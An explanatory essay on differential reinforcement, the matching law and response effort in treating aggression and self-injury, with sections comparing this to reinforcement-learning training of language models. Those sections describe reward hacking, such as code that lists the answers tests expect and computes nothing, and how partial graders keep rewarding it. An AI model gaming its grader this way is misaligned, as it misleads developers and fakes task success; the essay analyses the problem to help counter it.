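# When a better behavior displaces a worse one: relative payoff, response effort and reward hacking

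## Two behaviors competing for the same reward

A person or animal that can get the same thing in two ways tends to divide its behavior between them according to how much reward each brings. Behavior analysts, who study how the consequences of behavior change it, use this to treat aggression and self-injury by teaching an acceptable behavior that gets the same result as the harmful one, then trying to make it the better option. A related competition occurs when language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are trained, because a model can often get its training reward either by doing the task or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

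Henry, an eight-year-old boy with autism, had learned that aggression and disruption got him breaks from work. In *A parametric evaluation of the differential reinforcement of alternative behavior procedure*, Klar and Vollmer (2013) describe also giving him breaks when he asked for them. At first, an aggressive act and a request each earned an immediate 30-second break. Later, a request still brought the break at once, but after aggression Henry had to wait 30 seconds for it, or 60 seconds in other phases of the study.

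Henry was one of seven children with developmental disabilities in this research, which Athens and Vollmer (2010) first published as *An investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction* (Athens and Klar are the same person). As many as 30% of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities show self-injury or aggression, according to *Comparing Text-Based and Virtual Reality–Based Approaches for AI-Enhanced Instruction*, a trial of training methods for the people who work with them.

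### Different in form, the same in function

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence of a behavior, called a reinforcer, makes that behavior more likely to recur. A scolding reinforces a child's shouting if the child shouts more because of it, whatever the parent intended. Henry's reinforcer was the end of something unwelcome. This is negative reinforcement, which strengthens a behavior by taking something away. The name is easily confused with punishment, and Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, a psychology textbook chapter, includes a note that the two are different.

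The use of a request to replace aggression goes back to Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*. They first found that children's aggression, tantrums and self-injury were most likely when adults gave them little attention or when tasks were difficult. They then taught four children with developmental disabilities to ask for attention, for help, or for both, and the behavior problems decreased. They proposed that a tantrum and a request can serve the same purpose for the child even though they look different, so strengthening the request should weaken the tantrum. Behaviors that earn the same reinforcer are called functionally equivalent, and the treatment based on this idea is called functional communication training.

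The alternative response therefore has to earn the same reward as the problem behavior. A child who hits adults to escape a hard task has little use for a polite way to ask for a toy, but may well have a use for "I don't understand." To identify the reward, analysts start with a functional analysis, a set of short test sessions in which the problem behavior earns attention in one condition, a toy in another and a break from work in a third. They look for the conditions in which the behavior increases. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* (MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall, 2024) reports functional analyses for four autistic children. For three of them, the reward was toys or a tablet. The fourth, a ten-year-old named Leo, bit to get out of academic work such as reading a book, so his alternative response was to hand over a picture card that meant "BREAK".

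### When a behavior pays

Very few behaviors are rewarded every time, and the rule for when a reward comes strongly affects how people and animals act. Behavior analysts call this rule a schedule of reinforcement.

A ratio schedule delivers a reward after a certain number of responses. On a fixed-ratio 1 (FR 1) schedule, every response produces a reward; on FR 3, every third response does. MacNaul and colleagues used FR 1 for both Leo's biting and his card. A café that gives a free coffee after ten purchases is using FR 10. On a variable-ratio schedule, the required number of responses varies unpredictably. Baum (2025) gives gambling as an everyday example in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*.

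An interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed, and earlier responses go unrewarded. Baum compares this to waiting for an expected email, which you have to check for to get, though checking constantly won't make it arrive. In a variable-interval (VI) schedule, the time varies around an average. Henry's requests and his aggression were each rewarded on a VI 20 s schedule, with intervals from 1 to 40 seconds.

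Baum writes the difference as two formulas for the rate of reinforcement $R$ that a response rate $B$ produces. On a ratio schedule that takes $n$ responses on average,

$$R = \frac{B}{n},$$

and on an interval schedule with an average interval $t$,

$$R = \frac{1}{t + a/B},$$

where $a$ reflects how far responses come in bursts and equals 1 if their timing is roughly random. Put in Henry's 20 seconds, a third of a minute, with $a = 1$. Six responses a minute earn 2 reinforcers a minute. Twelve responses earn 2.4, and no amount of effort earns more than 3. On a ratio schedule that pays one response in three, going from six responses to twelve takes earnings from 2 to 4. Extra work keeps paying on a ratio schedule and soon stops paying on an interval schedule. Animals respond differently too: Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018), in *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability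 interval schedules*, found that rats pressed a lever faster on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule that delivered food at about the same rate.

Henry and Leo each faced concurrent schedules, meaning that two behaviors were available at once, each reinforced under its own rule. Research on concurrent schedules produced the matching law, the finding that the share of behavior given to an option approximates the share of reinforcement it yields. On two interval schedules, a child who nearly always asks can still get a break from an occasional outburst, because the interval for outbursts has usually run out in the meantime. Two ratio schedules give no such advantage to switching back and forth, because each response on the poorer option would have produced more reinforcement on the other.

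### Making the alternative pay better

The most direct way to weaken a behavior is extinction, which means withholding the reinforcer that has maintained it. People stop putting coins into a vending machine that no longer delivers drinks. For Leo, extinction would mean that the reading continues no matter how much he bites.

Analysts have usually combined extinction for the problem behavior with reinforcement for an alternative response. This is the traditional form of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior, or DRA, and Randall, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *Degrading Reinforcement Quality for Target Behavior During Differential Reinforcement Without Extinction*, credit it with a documented history of success. But extinction can be hard to carry out. If a child hits to escape a lesson, the adult has to continue the lesson while being hit. Klar and Vollmer note that in a clinic,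 the behavior may severely harm the child or the staff, the person may be too big or too strong for anyone to follow the procedure consistently, and the social setting may rule it out. Extinction can also cause extinction bursts, which Randall and colleagues describe as temporary increases in how often and how intensely the behavior occurs. A burst may be intolerable if the behavior is head-banging rather than whining.

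Kunnavatana, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Parameters of Reinforcement to Reduce Problem Behavior without Extinction*, warn that inconsistent extinction can be counter-therapeutic, and the schedules above suggest one reason. A parent who holds out nine times and gives in on the tenth is still reinforcing the behavior, but has moved it from FR 1 to something like a variable ratio of ten. People persist well on such schedules, as gambling shows. Giving in is understandable. *Kind Extinction*, which proposes a variation on the standard procedure, points out that clinicians are asking parents to refuse something they have given for years, and that parents may see giving it as a way of showing love.

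In *On the definition of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* (2020), Vollmer, Peters and colleagues argued that extinction should not be part of the definition of DRA. They defined DRA as providing "greater reinforcement, along at least one dimension" for one type of behavior while minimizing reinforcement for another. The dimension could be how often or how soon the reinforcer comes, how much of it there is, or how good it is. What Henry got counts as DRA on this definition, because his request was reinforced sooner than his aggression. Vollmer and colleagues still prefer extinction where it is possible, and "minimizing" means that the therapist should reinforce the problem behavior as little as circumstances allow. Their definition makes extinction one end of a scale, where the problem behavior gets no reinforcement, and treats the difference in reinforcement between the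 two behaviors as something therapists can measure and adjust.

Punishment makes a behavior less likely by following it with a consequence, such as a reprimand after each bite. DRA without extinction adds no such consequence. Biting still earns a break, and if biting declines, it does so because using the card earns a better one.

Rewarding a request and a problem behavior equally appears not to be enough to displace the problem behavior, at least in hard cases. MacNaul and colleagues describe a 1998 summary by Hagopian and colleagues of 21 hospital inpatients who received functional communication training. In 11 cases, therapists tried the training with the same consequence for the request and the problem behavior. None reached the target of a 90% reduction, and problem behavior rose by 17.4% on average. The inpatients probably had severe problem behavior that had long been rewarded, so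 the result may be worse than one would see in a typical home. MacNaul and colleagues also allow that equal consequences might be enough for some children. Still, the 11 cases are strong evidence against expecting a polite alternative to replace problem behavior simply because it is available and works.

In everyday life, the problem behavior may be rewarded better than its replacement. MacNaul and colleagues deliberately began with terms that favored the problem behavior. A bite got Leo an immediate break with an iPad, while the card got him a plain break after 35 seconds. They argue that problem behavior develops under similar conditions, which seems right because an adult can put off responding to a card much more easily than to a bite. In treatment, they reversed the advantage on one dimension at a time, while every bite still got him a break.

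### The same competition in training a language model

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to what might come next and sampling from them. These probabilities over possible outputs make the model a policy, which training adjusts. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of text. They then teach it skills such as mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain this use of reinforcement learning in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research.

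In outline, the procedure has a few steps that repeat many times:

- The training system gives the model a problem and draws several outputs from it. Because the model draws at random from its probabilities, the outputs differ.
- An automatic grader scores each output. For a mathematics problem it might compare the final answer with a known one; for a programming problem it might run the code against a set of tests.
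- An update changes the policy so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less so.

The reward is a number in a calculation, and the procedure works the same way whether or not the model wants anything. This is fairly close to behavior analysts' usage, since they too define a reinforcer by its effect on later behavior, without reference to feelings. Each output gets its own score, with no waiting period between rewards, so the arrangement looks much more like a ratio schedule than an interval one.

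Reward hacking means earning the training or test reward without doing the intended task. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is meant to put everything back where it belongs but is rewarded for how little clutter is visible. The robot can earn a high reward by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. In programming, the equivalent is code that contains a list of the answers the tests look for and computes nothing. An honest solution earns the reward by doing the intended task. For example, the robot puts a mug back in its own cupboard, or the code works on inputs that nobody tested.

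If the grader gives both outputs full marks, they are functionally equivalent in Carr and Durand's sense, because they receive the same reward despite differing completely in form. The counterpart of extinction is to repair the grader so that the hack scores nothing, and developers have good reason to do that when they can. But they can only withhold reward from hacks that they or their grader recognize, and if a check catches a hack only some of the time, the hack is still rewarded the rest of the time, like the child whose parent gives in on the tenth attempt.

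Both the therapist and the developer therefore need to know what lets the alternative win while the other behavior is still rewarded. The therapist has a large advantage, because an adult can easily tell a bite from a picture card and can delay the break after a bite but grant it immediately after the card. A grader that cannot distinguish a hack from an honest solution cannot reward them differently, which leaves the developer in the same position as the therapists in Hagopian's 11 cases. The honest solution then needs some other advantage, such as succeeding more often when the model attempts it or being easier for the model to produce. On hard problems, the hack may have the advantage instead. If honest attempts pass the tests one time in ten and the hack passes every time, the hack earns ten times as much reward per attempt, even though each success earns the same.

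## The matching law and its limits

The matching law comes from an experiment with three hungry pigeons. Richard Herrnstein of Harvard University reported it in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961). Each bird had two keys to peck, a red one on the left and a white one on the right. Each key ran its own variable-interval schedule, so at any moment food might be available on the red key, the white key, both or neither. A successful peck gave the bird four seconds of access to grain.

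Herrnstein kept the total at 40 reinforcers an hour and changed how the two keys shared it. In one condition, both keys paid every 3 minutes on average. In another, the averages were 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, so one key supplied about two-thirds of the food. At 1.8 and 9 minutes it supplied about 83%, and in the most extreme condition it supplied all of it. Each pair of schedules ran for 16 to 45 sessions of about 90 minutes, and Herrnstein analyzed only the last five. The share of pecks that a bird gave a key came within about 8% of the share of food it got there:

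$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the pecks on the two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reinforcers the bird actually collected from them.

This would be trivial if the birds had pecked only slightly more often than they ate, because a bird that gets food for every peck necessarily has the same share of pecks and of food on each key. But these birds pecked roughly 100 times per reinforcer. In his 1970 paper *On the Law of Effect* (translated as *Sobre a lei do efeito*, 2008), Herrnstein calculated that with the food split evenly, a bird could have put anything from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks on one key.

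The procedure included a changeover delay: for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys, no peck could earn food. Without this delay, two birds that got about 66% of their food from the red key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks on it. Herrnstein attributed this to food often arriving on the first peck after a switch, which reinforced switching itself. A child who hits, then asks, then gets a break may likewise be learning to hit and then ask.

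Matching doesn't seem to depend on the changeover delay being exactly 1.5 seconds. Herrnstein describes a 1967 experiment in which Shull and Pliskoff varied the delay from 0 to 20 seconds for rats that pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation. The rats matched at every delay above a certain minimum. People can need a changeover delay too. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) recounts an experiment by Catania and Cutts in which one button delivered a reward every 30 seconds on average and another never did. Most subjects pressed both until the experimenters added a changeover delay, which eliminated the useless presses.

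### Reinforcement from everything else

The equation above describes how behavior divides between two options, but it leaves open how much of either behavior there will be. Herrnstein's 1970 paper dealt with this by treating every behavior as a choice, even when the experimenter provides only one key. A pigeon alone with a key can still preen, look around or do nothing much, and presumably gets something out of that. If all its behavior adds up to a constant $k$, and the key's share of behavior matches its share of reinforcement, then

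$$B=\frac{kR}{R+R_e},$$

where $R_e$ is the background reinforcement, meaning whatever the animal gets from everything else. The constant $k$ is the highest response rate the animal could reach. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* gives a convenient way to read $R_e$: when the key pays at exactly that rate, the animal responds at half its maximum.

Since $R_e$ is in the denominator, a behavior should decline when other reinforcement increases, even if its own reinforcement stays the same. Herrnstein checked this against Catania's pigeon data. One option delivered 20 reinforcers an hour throughout, while the other varied from 0 to 40. The fitted values were 75 pecks a minute for $k$ and 9 reinforcers an hour for the background. When the other option delivers none, the equation gives $75 \times 20/(20+9)$, or about 52 pecks a minute on the constant option.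 When it delivers 40 an hour, the denominator rises to 69 and the rate drops to about 22. The pigeons' pecking followed this curve fairly closely.

Catania also ran a version that rules out the possibility that the birds pecked less on the unchanged option only because they were busy with the other one. A light now signaled when food was ready on the other option, so the birds rarely pecked there except to collect it. Pecking on the unchanged option still fell by nearly as much, so the competing food was enough to reduce it even when the birds did little work for that food.

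McDowell describes similar evidence from people in *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect* (1982). In an experiment by Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan, volunteers pressed two buttons for money. One button always paid 70 times an hour. As the experimenters raised the other button's rate from 5 to 211 times an hour, people pressed the unchanged button less. The equation accounted for about 97% of the variation for each of the two people whose data McDowell shows.

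McDowell used the idea to treat a 22-year-old man with a mild intellectual disability, whose defiance of his parents sometimes escalated to assault. Their attention appeared to reinforce the defiance. Extinction risked provoking an assault, and the parents were reluctant to enforce time-outs. So McDowell arranged for the man to earn points, exchangeable for money, for hygiene, job and educational tasks, without intervening on the defiance directly. Over the first eight weeks, episodes fell by about 80%, from almost daily to roughly one a week. This was a single case, and the original conditions were not reinstated to test the effect, so another change in the household could explain the drop. But the drop was large and in the direction the equation predicted.

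McDowell also questions a common rationale for DRA, that the person physically can't do the reinforced behavior and the problem behavior at the same time. For example, a child can't do arithmetic at a desk while running around the room. McDowell thinks this is beside the point, because the child can stop doing arithmetic at any moment, just as a pigeon that can't peck two keys at once can leave one for the other. The child's choice should depend on how much better the reinforcement is for arithmetic than for running around.

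The equation assumes that one reinforcer can substitute for another. McDowell notes that food and water are an extreme exception. An animal given free water may eat more and therefore work harder for food. Similarly, plenty of toys may give a child who hits to escape work little reason to stop, at least if the work continues.

### Sensitivity and bias

Strict matching works only if the two options differ in nothing except how much they pay. Herrnstein did not expect it to hold if one response took considerably more effort, or if the two responses earned different kinds of food. In 1974, Baum proposed a version that can absorb such differences, now known as the generalized matching law:

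$$\log\frac{B_1}{B_2}=a\,\log\frac{R_1}{R_2}+\log b$$

Without the logarithms, this is $B_1/B_2=b\,(R_1/R_2)^a$. The exponent $a$ is sensitivity, or how strongly choice follows relative reinforcement. It is unrelated to the $a$ for bursts in the interval-schedule formula. The multiplier $b$ is bias, a constant preference for one option caused by something other than relative reinforcement, such as a key that is easier to press. If $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, the equation reduces to strict matching.

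Suppose one option delivers 40 reinforcers an hour and the other delivers 20. Under strict matching, behavior splits 2:1. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and no bias, the split is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74:1, so the better option gets 64% of the behavior instead of 67%. Behavior analysts call this undermatching, because behavior favors the better option by less than the reinforcement ratio.

When sensitivity is below 1, the extra reinforcement needed grows as the target ratio rises. Under strict matching, a therapist who wants nine requests for every outburst would need to reinforce requests nine times as often as outbursts. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the therapist would need to reinforce them $9^{1/0.8}$, or nearly 16, times as often.

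Bias can outweigh a higher rate of reinforcement. Suppose requests still bring 40 reinforcers an hour and outbursts 20, but the child would make half as many requests as outbursts if both were reinforced equally often, perhaps because asking is harder. Then $b=0.5$, and the ratio of requests to outbursts falls from 1.74 to 0.87, so the child has more outbursts than requests even though requests are reinforced twice as often.

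Sensitivity and bias both depend on the experimental arrangement as well as on the animal. When Herrnstein removed the changeover delay, the bird that gave 56% of its pecks to a key with 66% of the food had a sensitivity of only about 0.35, assuming it had no bias. In *Time Allocation, Induction, and Matching Theory*, Baum (2026) fits the equation to data from a pigeon in an experiment by Alsop and Elliffe and gets a sensitivity of 0.82 and a bias of 1.41. With equal food on both keys, this bird would therefore have pecked one key 1.41 times as often as the other.

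### Combining rate, amount and delay

Reinforcers also differ in size and in how soon they arrive. In 1969, Baum and Rachlin proposed multiplying the ratios together:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2}=\frac{R_1}{R_2}\cdot\frac{A_1}{A_2}\cdot\frac{I_1}{I_2}$$

This is the concatenated matching law, where $A$ is the amount of each reinforcer and $I$ is its immediacy, the reciprocal of the delay. Suppose a request produces a break half as often as an outburst does, but the break is twice as long and starts after 10 seconds instead of 30. The child should then make $\tfrac12\times2\times3=3$ requests for every outburst. This form of the law is the most useful one for a therapist who can't do much about how often outbursts are reinforced, because an advantage in one respect can make up for a disadvantage in another.

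Baum gives a more general version of the multiplication, in which each dimension has its own sensitivity, but says that researchers have tested it only in a limited way, for rate and amount. The formula also has a mathematical problem when a delay is zero. The delay for Henry's requests was zero, which has an infinite reciprocal, so the formula predicts that he would never hit again. Later models of delay avoid this by adding a constant to the denominator.

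The matching law can also be used to measure preferences. Herrnstein suggested that if two reinforcers differ in kind, one could assume that the animal follows the law and infer from its choices how much it values each one. This is useful for comparing a tablet with a picture book, but the same data can't then count as evidence for the law, because the analyst has chosen the values to make the equation fit.

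### Why ratio schedules push toward one option

On ratio schedules, an occasional visit to the poorer option gains nothing. Herrnstein's 1970 example is a pair of keys that pay once per 50 pecks and once per 200. Then $R_1=B_1/50$ and $R_2=B_2/200$, which means

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2}=4\cdot\frac{B_1}{B_2}.$$

The reinforcement ratio is always four times the response ratio, so the two can't be equal unless the animal abandons one key. A bird that pecks both keys equally gets 80% of its food from the key that requires fewer pecks per reward. If it moves 80% of its pecks to that key, it gets 94% of its food there, and if it moves 94%, it gets more than 98%. Each shift toward matching raises that key's share of the food again, until all the pecks are on one key. Herrnstein and Loveland tested pigeons on pairs of variable-ratio schedules in 1975 and found that they came to peck almost exclusively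 at one key, usually the one that required fewer pecks per reward.

Exclusive choice of the better option earns the most when each response has a fixed chance of reinforcement. Herrnstein considers an animal with a 0.4 chance of reinforcement on each response to one option and 0.1 on the other. From 100 responses, it can expect 34 reinforcers if it divides them 80 to 20, in proportion to the chances, and 40 if it puts them all on the better option.

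*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* (Banks and Negus, 2012) reviews a study in which rhesus monkeys chose between two levers. Both offered the same dose of cocaine for five presses, but one delivered it only every second or every fourth time. The monkeys consistently chose the lever that delivered it more often.

Rats on a more complicated task did not reliably settle on the best option. In *Large-N Rat Data Enables Phenotyping of Risky Decision-Making* (2022), Vonder Haar, Frankot and colleagues pooled data from 109 rats that chose among four holes. Each hole had its own chance of delivering food pellets and its own penalty, a time-out during which the rat could earn nothing. The best hole yielded about 13.7 pellets a minute and the second best about 9.8, so a rat should eventually have chosen only the best one. Individual rats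 rarely did, and the group never did. About half of the rats had brain injuries, but the uninjured ones didn't settle on one hole either. The generalized matching law also fitted individual rats poorly.

Undermatching may account for part of this. Suppose each response on one option pays $m$ times as well as a response on the other. Putting $R_1/R_2=m\,B_1/B_2$ into the generalized law, with no bias, gives

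$$\frac{B_1}{B_2}=m^{\,a/(1-a)}.$$

At a sensitivity of 0.8, the exponent is 4, so a fourfold advantage leads to a split of 256 to 1, which is practically exclusive. But a 1.4-fold advantage, roughly the gap between the rats' two best holes, leads to a split of only about 4 to 1. These figures are rough, because the value of 0.8 comes mostly from interval schedules and may not carry over.

This matters for treatment because clinicians usually reinforce every request, and when extinction isn't possible they often end up reinforcing every problem behavior too. Leo's biting and his use of the picture card were both reinforced every time (FR 1). The matching law then holds however the child behaves. If 70% of the responses are bites, 70% of the breaks come from biting. Baum suggests removing this artifact by subtracting the reinforced responses before fitting the equation, but on FR 1 that would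 leave no responses to fit. Matching between two behaviors that are both reinforced every time is therefore very little evidence for the law.

The generalized law suggests that small differences could become decisive on such schedules. With equal ratios, $m=1$ and the split depends only on bias, which the same algebra raises to the power $1/(1-a)$, or the fifth power at a sensitivity of 0.8. A child with a 1.5 to 1 bias toward hitting would end up hitting more than seven times for each request. This is an extrapolation, but it would help explain why equal consequences worked so poorly in Hagopian's 11 hospital cases, where the problem behavior was established long before the request. It also suggests that a modest advantage in delay, quality or effort might be enough to shift most behavior to the request. A small advantage could have the same effect in language-model training, which scores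 each output separately.

### Matching or maximizing?

On two ratio schedules, an animal that matches by choosing only the option that requires fewer responses per reward also earns as much reward as it can. This raises the question of whether matching is just a result of maximizing reward.

With two interval schedules, as in Herrnstein's 1961 experiment, a bird that matched and a bird that maximized would behave identically, at least under the interval-schedule formula. With the burst constant set to 1, that formula gives $R=B/(1+tB)$, where $t$ is the average interval. One more peck on a key then adds $1/(1+tB)^2$ to the food the bird gets. The bird gets the most food when an extra peck adds the same amount on both keys, which happens when $tB$ is the same for both. The food per peck, $1/(1+tB)$, is then also the same on both keys, which is what matching means.

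Matching and maximizing predict different behavior when one key is on an interval schedule and the other on a ratio schedule. Suppose a bird makes 60 pecks a minute, the interval key makes a reinforcer available once a minute on average, and the ratio key reinforces one peck in 30. To match, the bird should give the interval key 29 pecks and the ratio key 31, since each key then delivers one reinforcer per 30 pecks. It gets 2 reinforcers a minute. If it gave the interval key only four or five pecks a minute and the ratio key the rest, it would get about 2.7. A few pecks a minute on the interval key produce nearly as many reinforcers as constant pecking, so most of the 29 pecks would be better spent on the ratio key.

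Herrnstein ran this kind of experiment with four pigeons, using average intervals from 15 seconds to 2 minutes and ratios from 20 to 160. The birds stayed close to matching, though they pecked about twice as fast on the ratio key. The evidence against maximizing is decent but not overwhelming, because for most pairs of schedules the birds chose one key, and any animal that does that will match. A 2-second changeover delay also made brief checks of the interval key less worthwhile than in the example above.

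Herrnstein later worked with William Vaughan on melioration, an explanation of how an animal could arrive at matching without maximizing. The animal compares what each option currently returns for the time or effort it puts in, and shifts toward the one with the higher return until the returns are equal, which is the matching point. It never compares one overall division of its time with another. In the example, a bird making four or five pecks a minute on the interval key would get food there for every five or six pecks, compared with every 30 on the ratio key. Under melioration, it would shift toward the interval key and get less food overall.

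Prelec (1982) gives another case where matching reduces overall reward. He compares three rules of choice in a single experiment. Momentary maximizing, or always picking the option more likely to be rewarded right now, makes the animal alternate strictly and produces an overall reward rate of 3.48. Matching produces 3.00, the lowest of the three. He adds that many day-to-day decisions have the same feature.

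*Short-Term and Long-Term Effects of Reinforcers on Choice*, by Buckner, Green and Myerson, reports evidence against melioration too. They gave pigeons food on two schedules and inserted a 15-minute period without food into the middle of every third session. The birds divided their time in line with the food, as usual, and their preference stayed the same during the food-free periods and in extinction. This suggests that preference depends on a longer history than the current returns, although they also found short-term effects of individual reinforcers.

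Psychologists still disagree about whether choices follow overall reward rates or the latest outcome, and the answer may vary with the task. Vonder Haar and colleagues point out that the best evidence for matching to overall rates comes from stable conditions that the animal has had time to learn, while the best evidence for control by the latest outcome comes from conditions that change quickly. Their own rats' behavior didn't fit either account well. For treatment, the cautious assumption is that a better behavior won't displace a worse one just because it brings more total benefit. A child might get more breaks a day by always asking, but still keep hitting if each hit gets them more than each request does.

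### How well the equations fit

Animals on concurrent interval schedules fit the generalized law well. Taylor, Tevis and Morris summarize this literature in *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026). They give a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 and report that the equation accounts for 90% or more of the variation in choice. The law also applies to reinforcers other than food. Banks and Negus report that choices between doses of cocaine, opioids or a barbiturate follow it when the schedules are variable-interval. Most of the animals in the drug-choice studies they review were monkeys.

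People have been less predictable. Taylor and colleagues describe the results of early human experiments on the generalized law as more variable and often a poor fit to it. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* similarly notes that college students' response rates vary a lot but change fairly little with the schedule.

Some of the best fits for Herrnstein's single-response equation come from people. In the 20 data sets McDowell counts from people pressing buttons for money, the equation explained 96% of the variation on average, compared with 90% in nine sets from pigeons and rats. But the human experiments covered a range of reinforcement rates about 50% wider, and a wider range makes the fit look better. A curve with two adjustable numbers is also easy to fit to a few points. McDowell's most striking clinical fit, over 99% for an 11-year-old boy whose family's reprimands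 reinforced his scratching, is based on four observation periods.

Background reinforcement ($R_e$) could explain some of the insensitivity. If $R_e$ is 5 an hour, doubling a behavior's reinforcement from 50 to 100 an hour raises its response rate only from 91% to 95% of the maximum. If $R_e$ is 50, the same change raises it from 50% to 67%. So a person in a bare room with a single button may press at nearly full speed on almost any schedule. Pigeons provide some support. Their response rates are less sensitive to reinforcement than rats' are, and their fitted $R_e$ is much lower. When Smith and colleagues gave pigeons a second source of reinforcement, the birds responded more like rats.

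Procedure also affects how closely people follow the generalized matching law. According to Taylor and colleagues, the fit is closer when signals indicate which schedule is richer and when reinforcement is more frequent. Their 2026 study applied the law to where children with developmental disabilities chose to play. A line of tape divided a room in half, with toys on both sides. A therapist changed sides every two minutes of an eight-minute session, and chatted and played with the child only when they were on the same side. Four children had seemed indifferent to this company. The researchers then found out which interactions each child liked, such as tossing a ball back and forth, and had the therapist offer those instead. For three of the four, sensitivity improved and bias toward one side shrank.

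The comparison is between one session before the change and one after it, and the effect lasted better for some children than for others. Still, it suggests that low sensitivity in people can reflect a weak reinforcer. The children had been offered something more worth crossing the room for, and were no better at telling where the therapist was. When a child barely responds to a difference in reinforcement, the therapist should therefore check whether the supposed reinforcer actually reinforces the child's behavior.

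## Response effort: why the cheaper behavior tends to win

Response effort is the work a behavior takes, in force, number of movements, steps or time. It is one of the most likely sources of bias in the generalized matching law. If a boy can end a lesson with one swing of his arm, a polite sentence that takes several hand signs is a poor substitute, even if it works every time.

### Horner and Day's three experiments

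Carr and Durand had shown that a request could replace aggression if it produced the same result. Horner and Day (1991), in *The effects of response efficiency on functionally equivalent competing behaviors*, asked why some requests that produce the same result still fail. They proposed that a request can fail when it is less efficient than the behavior it is meant to replace, meaning that it takes more physical effort, requires more responses per reinforcer, or brings the reinforcer after a longer delay. They tested each factor in a separate experiment, each with one participant who had a severe intellectual disability.

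Paul, who was 12, used aggression to get out of difficult tasks. Horner and Day taught him to use sign language to ask to leave. His aggression continued when he had to sign a whole sentence, "I want to go, please," but fell when the single sign "break" was enough.

Peter, who was 14, could get help with hard work by signing for it. The sign was the same in both conditions, but he had to make it three times to get help in one (FR 3) and only once in the other (FR 1). His problem behavior persisted under FR 3 and dropped under FR 1.

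Mary, who was 27, made the same request for a break in both versions of the experiment, but the break came after 20 seconds in one and after 1 second in the other. The request displaced her problem behavior only when the wait was 1 second.

In all three experiments, the less efficient request served the same function as the problem behavior but failed to replace it. Mary's case is the best evidence against the simpler explanation that people keep hitting because they haven't properly learned to ask. The slow and quick versions of the request required the same skill from her.

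Response efficiency combines effort, schedule and delay, but there is no rule for weighing them against each other, such as how many seconds of waiting equal one extra sign. This makes it too easy to explain any result afterwards. If the child went on hitting, one can say that hitting must have been more efficient. Horner and Day avoided this problem by changing one factor at a time, so that anyone could tell in advance which version of the request was more efficient. But a therapist can't use the concept alone to predict whether a card that is easy to hand over but slow to get a response will win out over a spoken request that is hard to say but works at once.

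### An easier request while aggression still pays

Richman, Wacker and Winborn (2001), in *Response efficiency during functional communication training*, tested the effect of effort when extinction is not available. They studied a young child with developmental delays whose aggression was maintained by positive reinforcement, meaning that it got the child something rather than letting the child escape something. They reinforced both requests and aggression on concurrent schedules and varied how much work a request took. The child shifted toward requests when they were easier, even though aggression was still reinforced.

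A person with autism faced a similar choice with a picture-exchange system, in which the user asks for something by handing over pictures. The researchers varied the effort by changing the number of steps in the exchange. Aggression earned the same preferred item, but only every third time. When the exchange was short, the participant made requests and aggression fell, but when it was long, requests did not displace aggression.

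The formula for ratio schedules in the previous section gives a rough idea of how large an effect of effort this result implies. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and no bias, an option that yields three times as much reinforcement per response should be favored by $3^4$, or 81 to 1. For aggression just to draw level, there would have to be a bias toward it of about $81^{1/5}$, or 2.4 to 1. The result can also be described as an effect of schedule, because if each step of the exchange counts as a response, the long exchange is a higher ratio. Peter's three signs have the same ambiguity, since signing three times is both a leaner schedule and more work. For responses that consist of repeated movements, effort and schedule are partly the same thing.

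### Making the problem behavior harder

A therapist can also leave the alternative as it is and make the problem behavior harder to perform. Zhou, Goff and Iwata (2000) did this in *Effects of increased response effort on self-injury and object manipulation as competing responses*. Their four participants had profound developmental disabilities and injured themselves by mouthing their hands. They did this whether or not anyone reacted, which suggests that the sensation itself reinforced the behavior. Extinction in the usual sense is very difficult in such cases because no adult is delivering a reinforcer that could be withheld.

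The participants had objects to handle, but at first they mostly mouthed their hands. Zhou and colleagues then had them wear soft, flexible sleeves that made it somewhat harder to bend the elbow, though they could still get their hands to their mouths. Hand mouthing decreased and they handled the objects more.

Object handling increased because the objects became the better option, even though no one had improved them, as Herrnstein's equation with background reinforcement would predict. If the sleeves had merely made movement tiring, both behaviors should have declined, or at least object handling shouldn't have increased.

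Aggression is harder to treat by increasing effort. A sleeve can stiffen an elbow, but few acceptable devices make it harder to hit someone, and attempts to reduce aggression this way have had mixed results. A sleeve is also a mild physical restriction, so its use must be justified, and its effect may end when it comes off.

People also seem to choose easier forms of problem behavior over harder ones. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that mild and severe forms tend to occur together, and that the milder, less effortful forms predominate unless adults' responses prevent it. A child who can get a break by whining has little reason to throw a chair. This is encouraging for treatment because severe behavior is often not the easiest option, even before anyone teaches the child to make a request. But if staff count only severe acts, a child who has moved from hitting to whining will appear to have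 stopped the problem behavior altogether.

### How far a few cases go

The evidence in these studies that an easier request displaces aggression or similar behavior comes from three people: Paul, Richman's participant and the user of the picture exchange. Peter is a fourth if three signs count as more effort than one. Zhou and colleagues tested the reverse manipulation with four more people, using a different behavior and a different kind of reinforcer.

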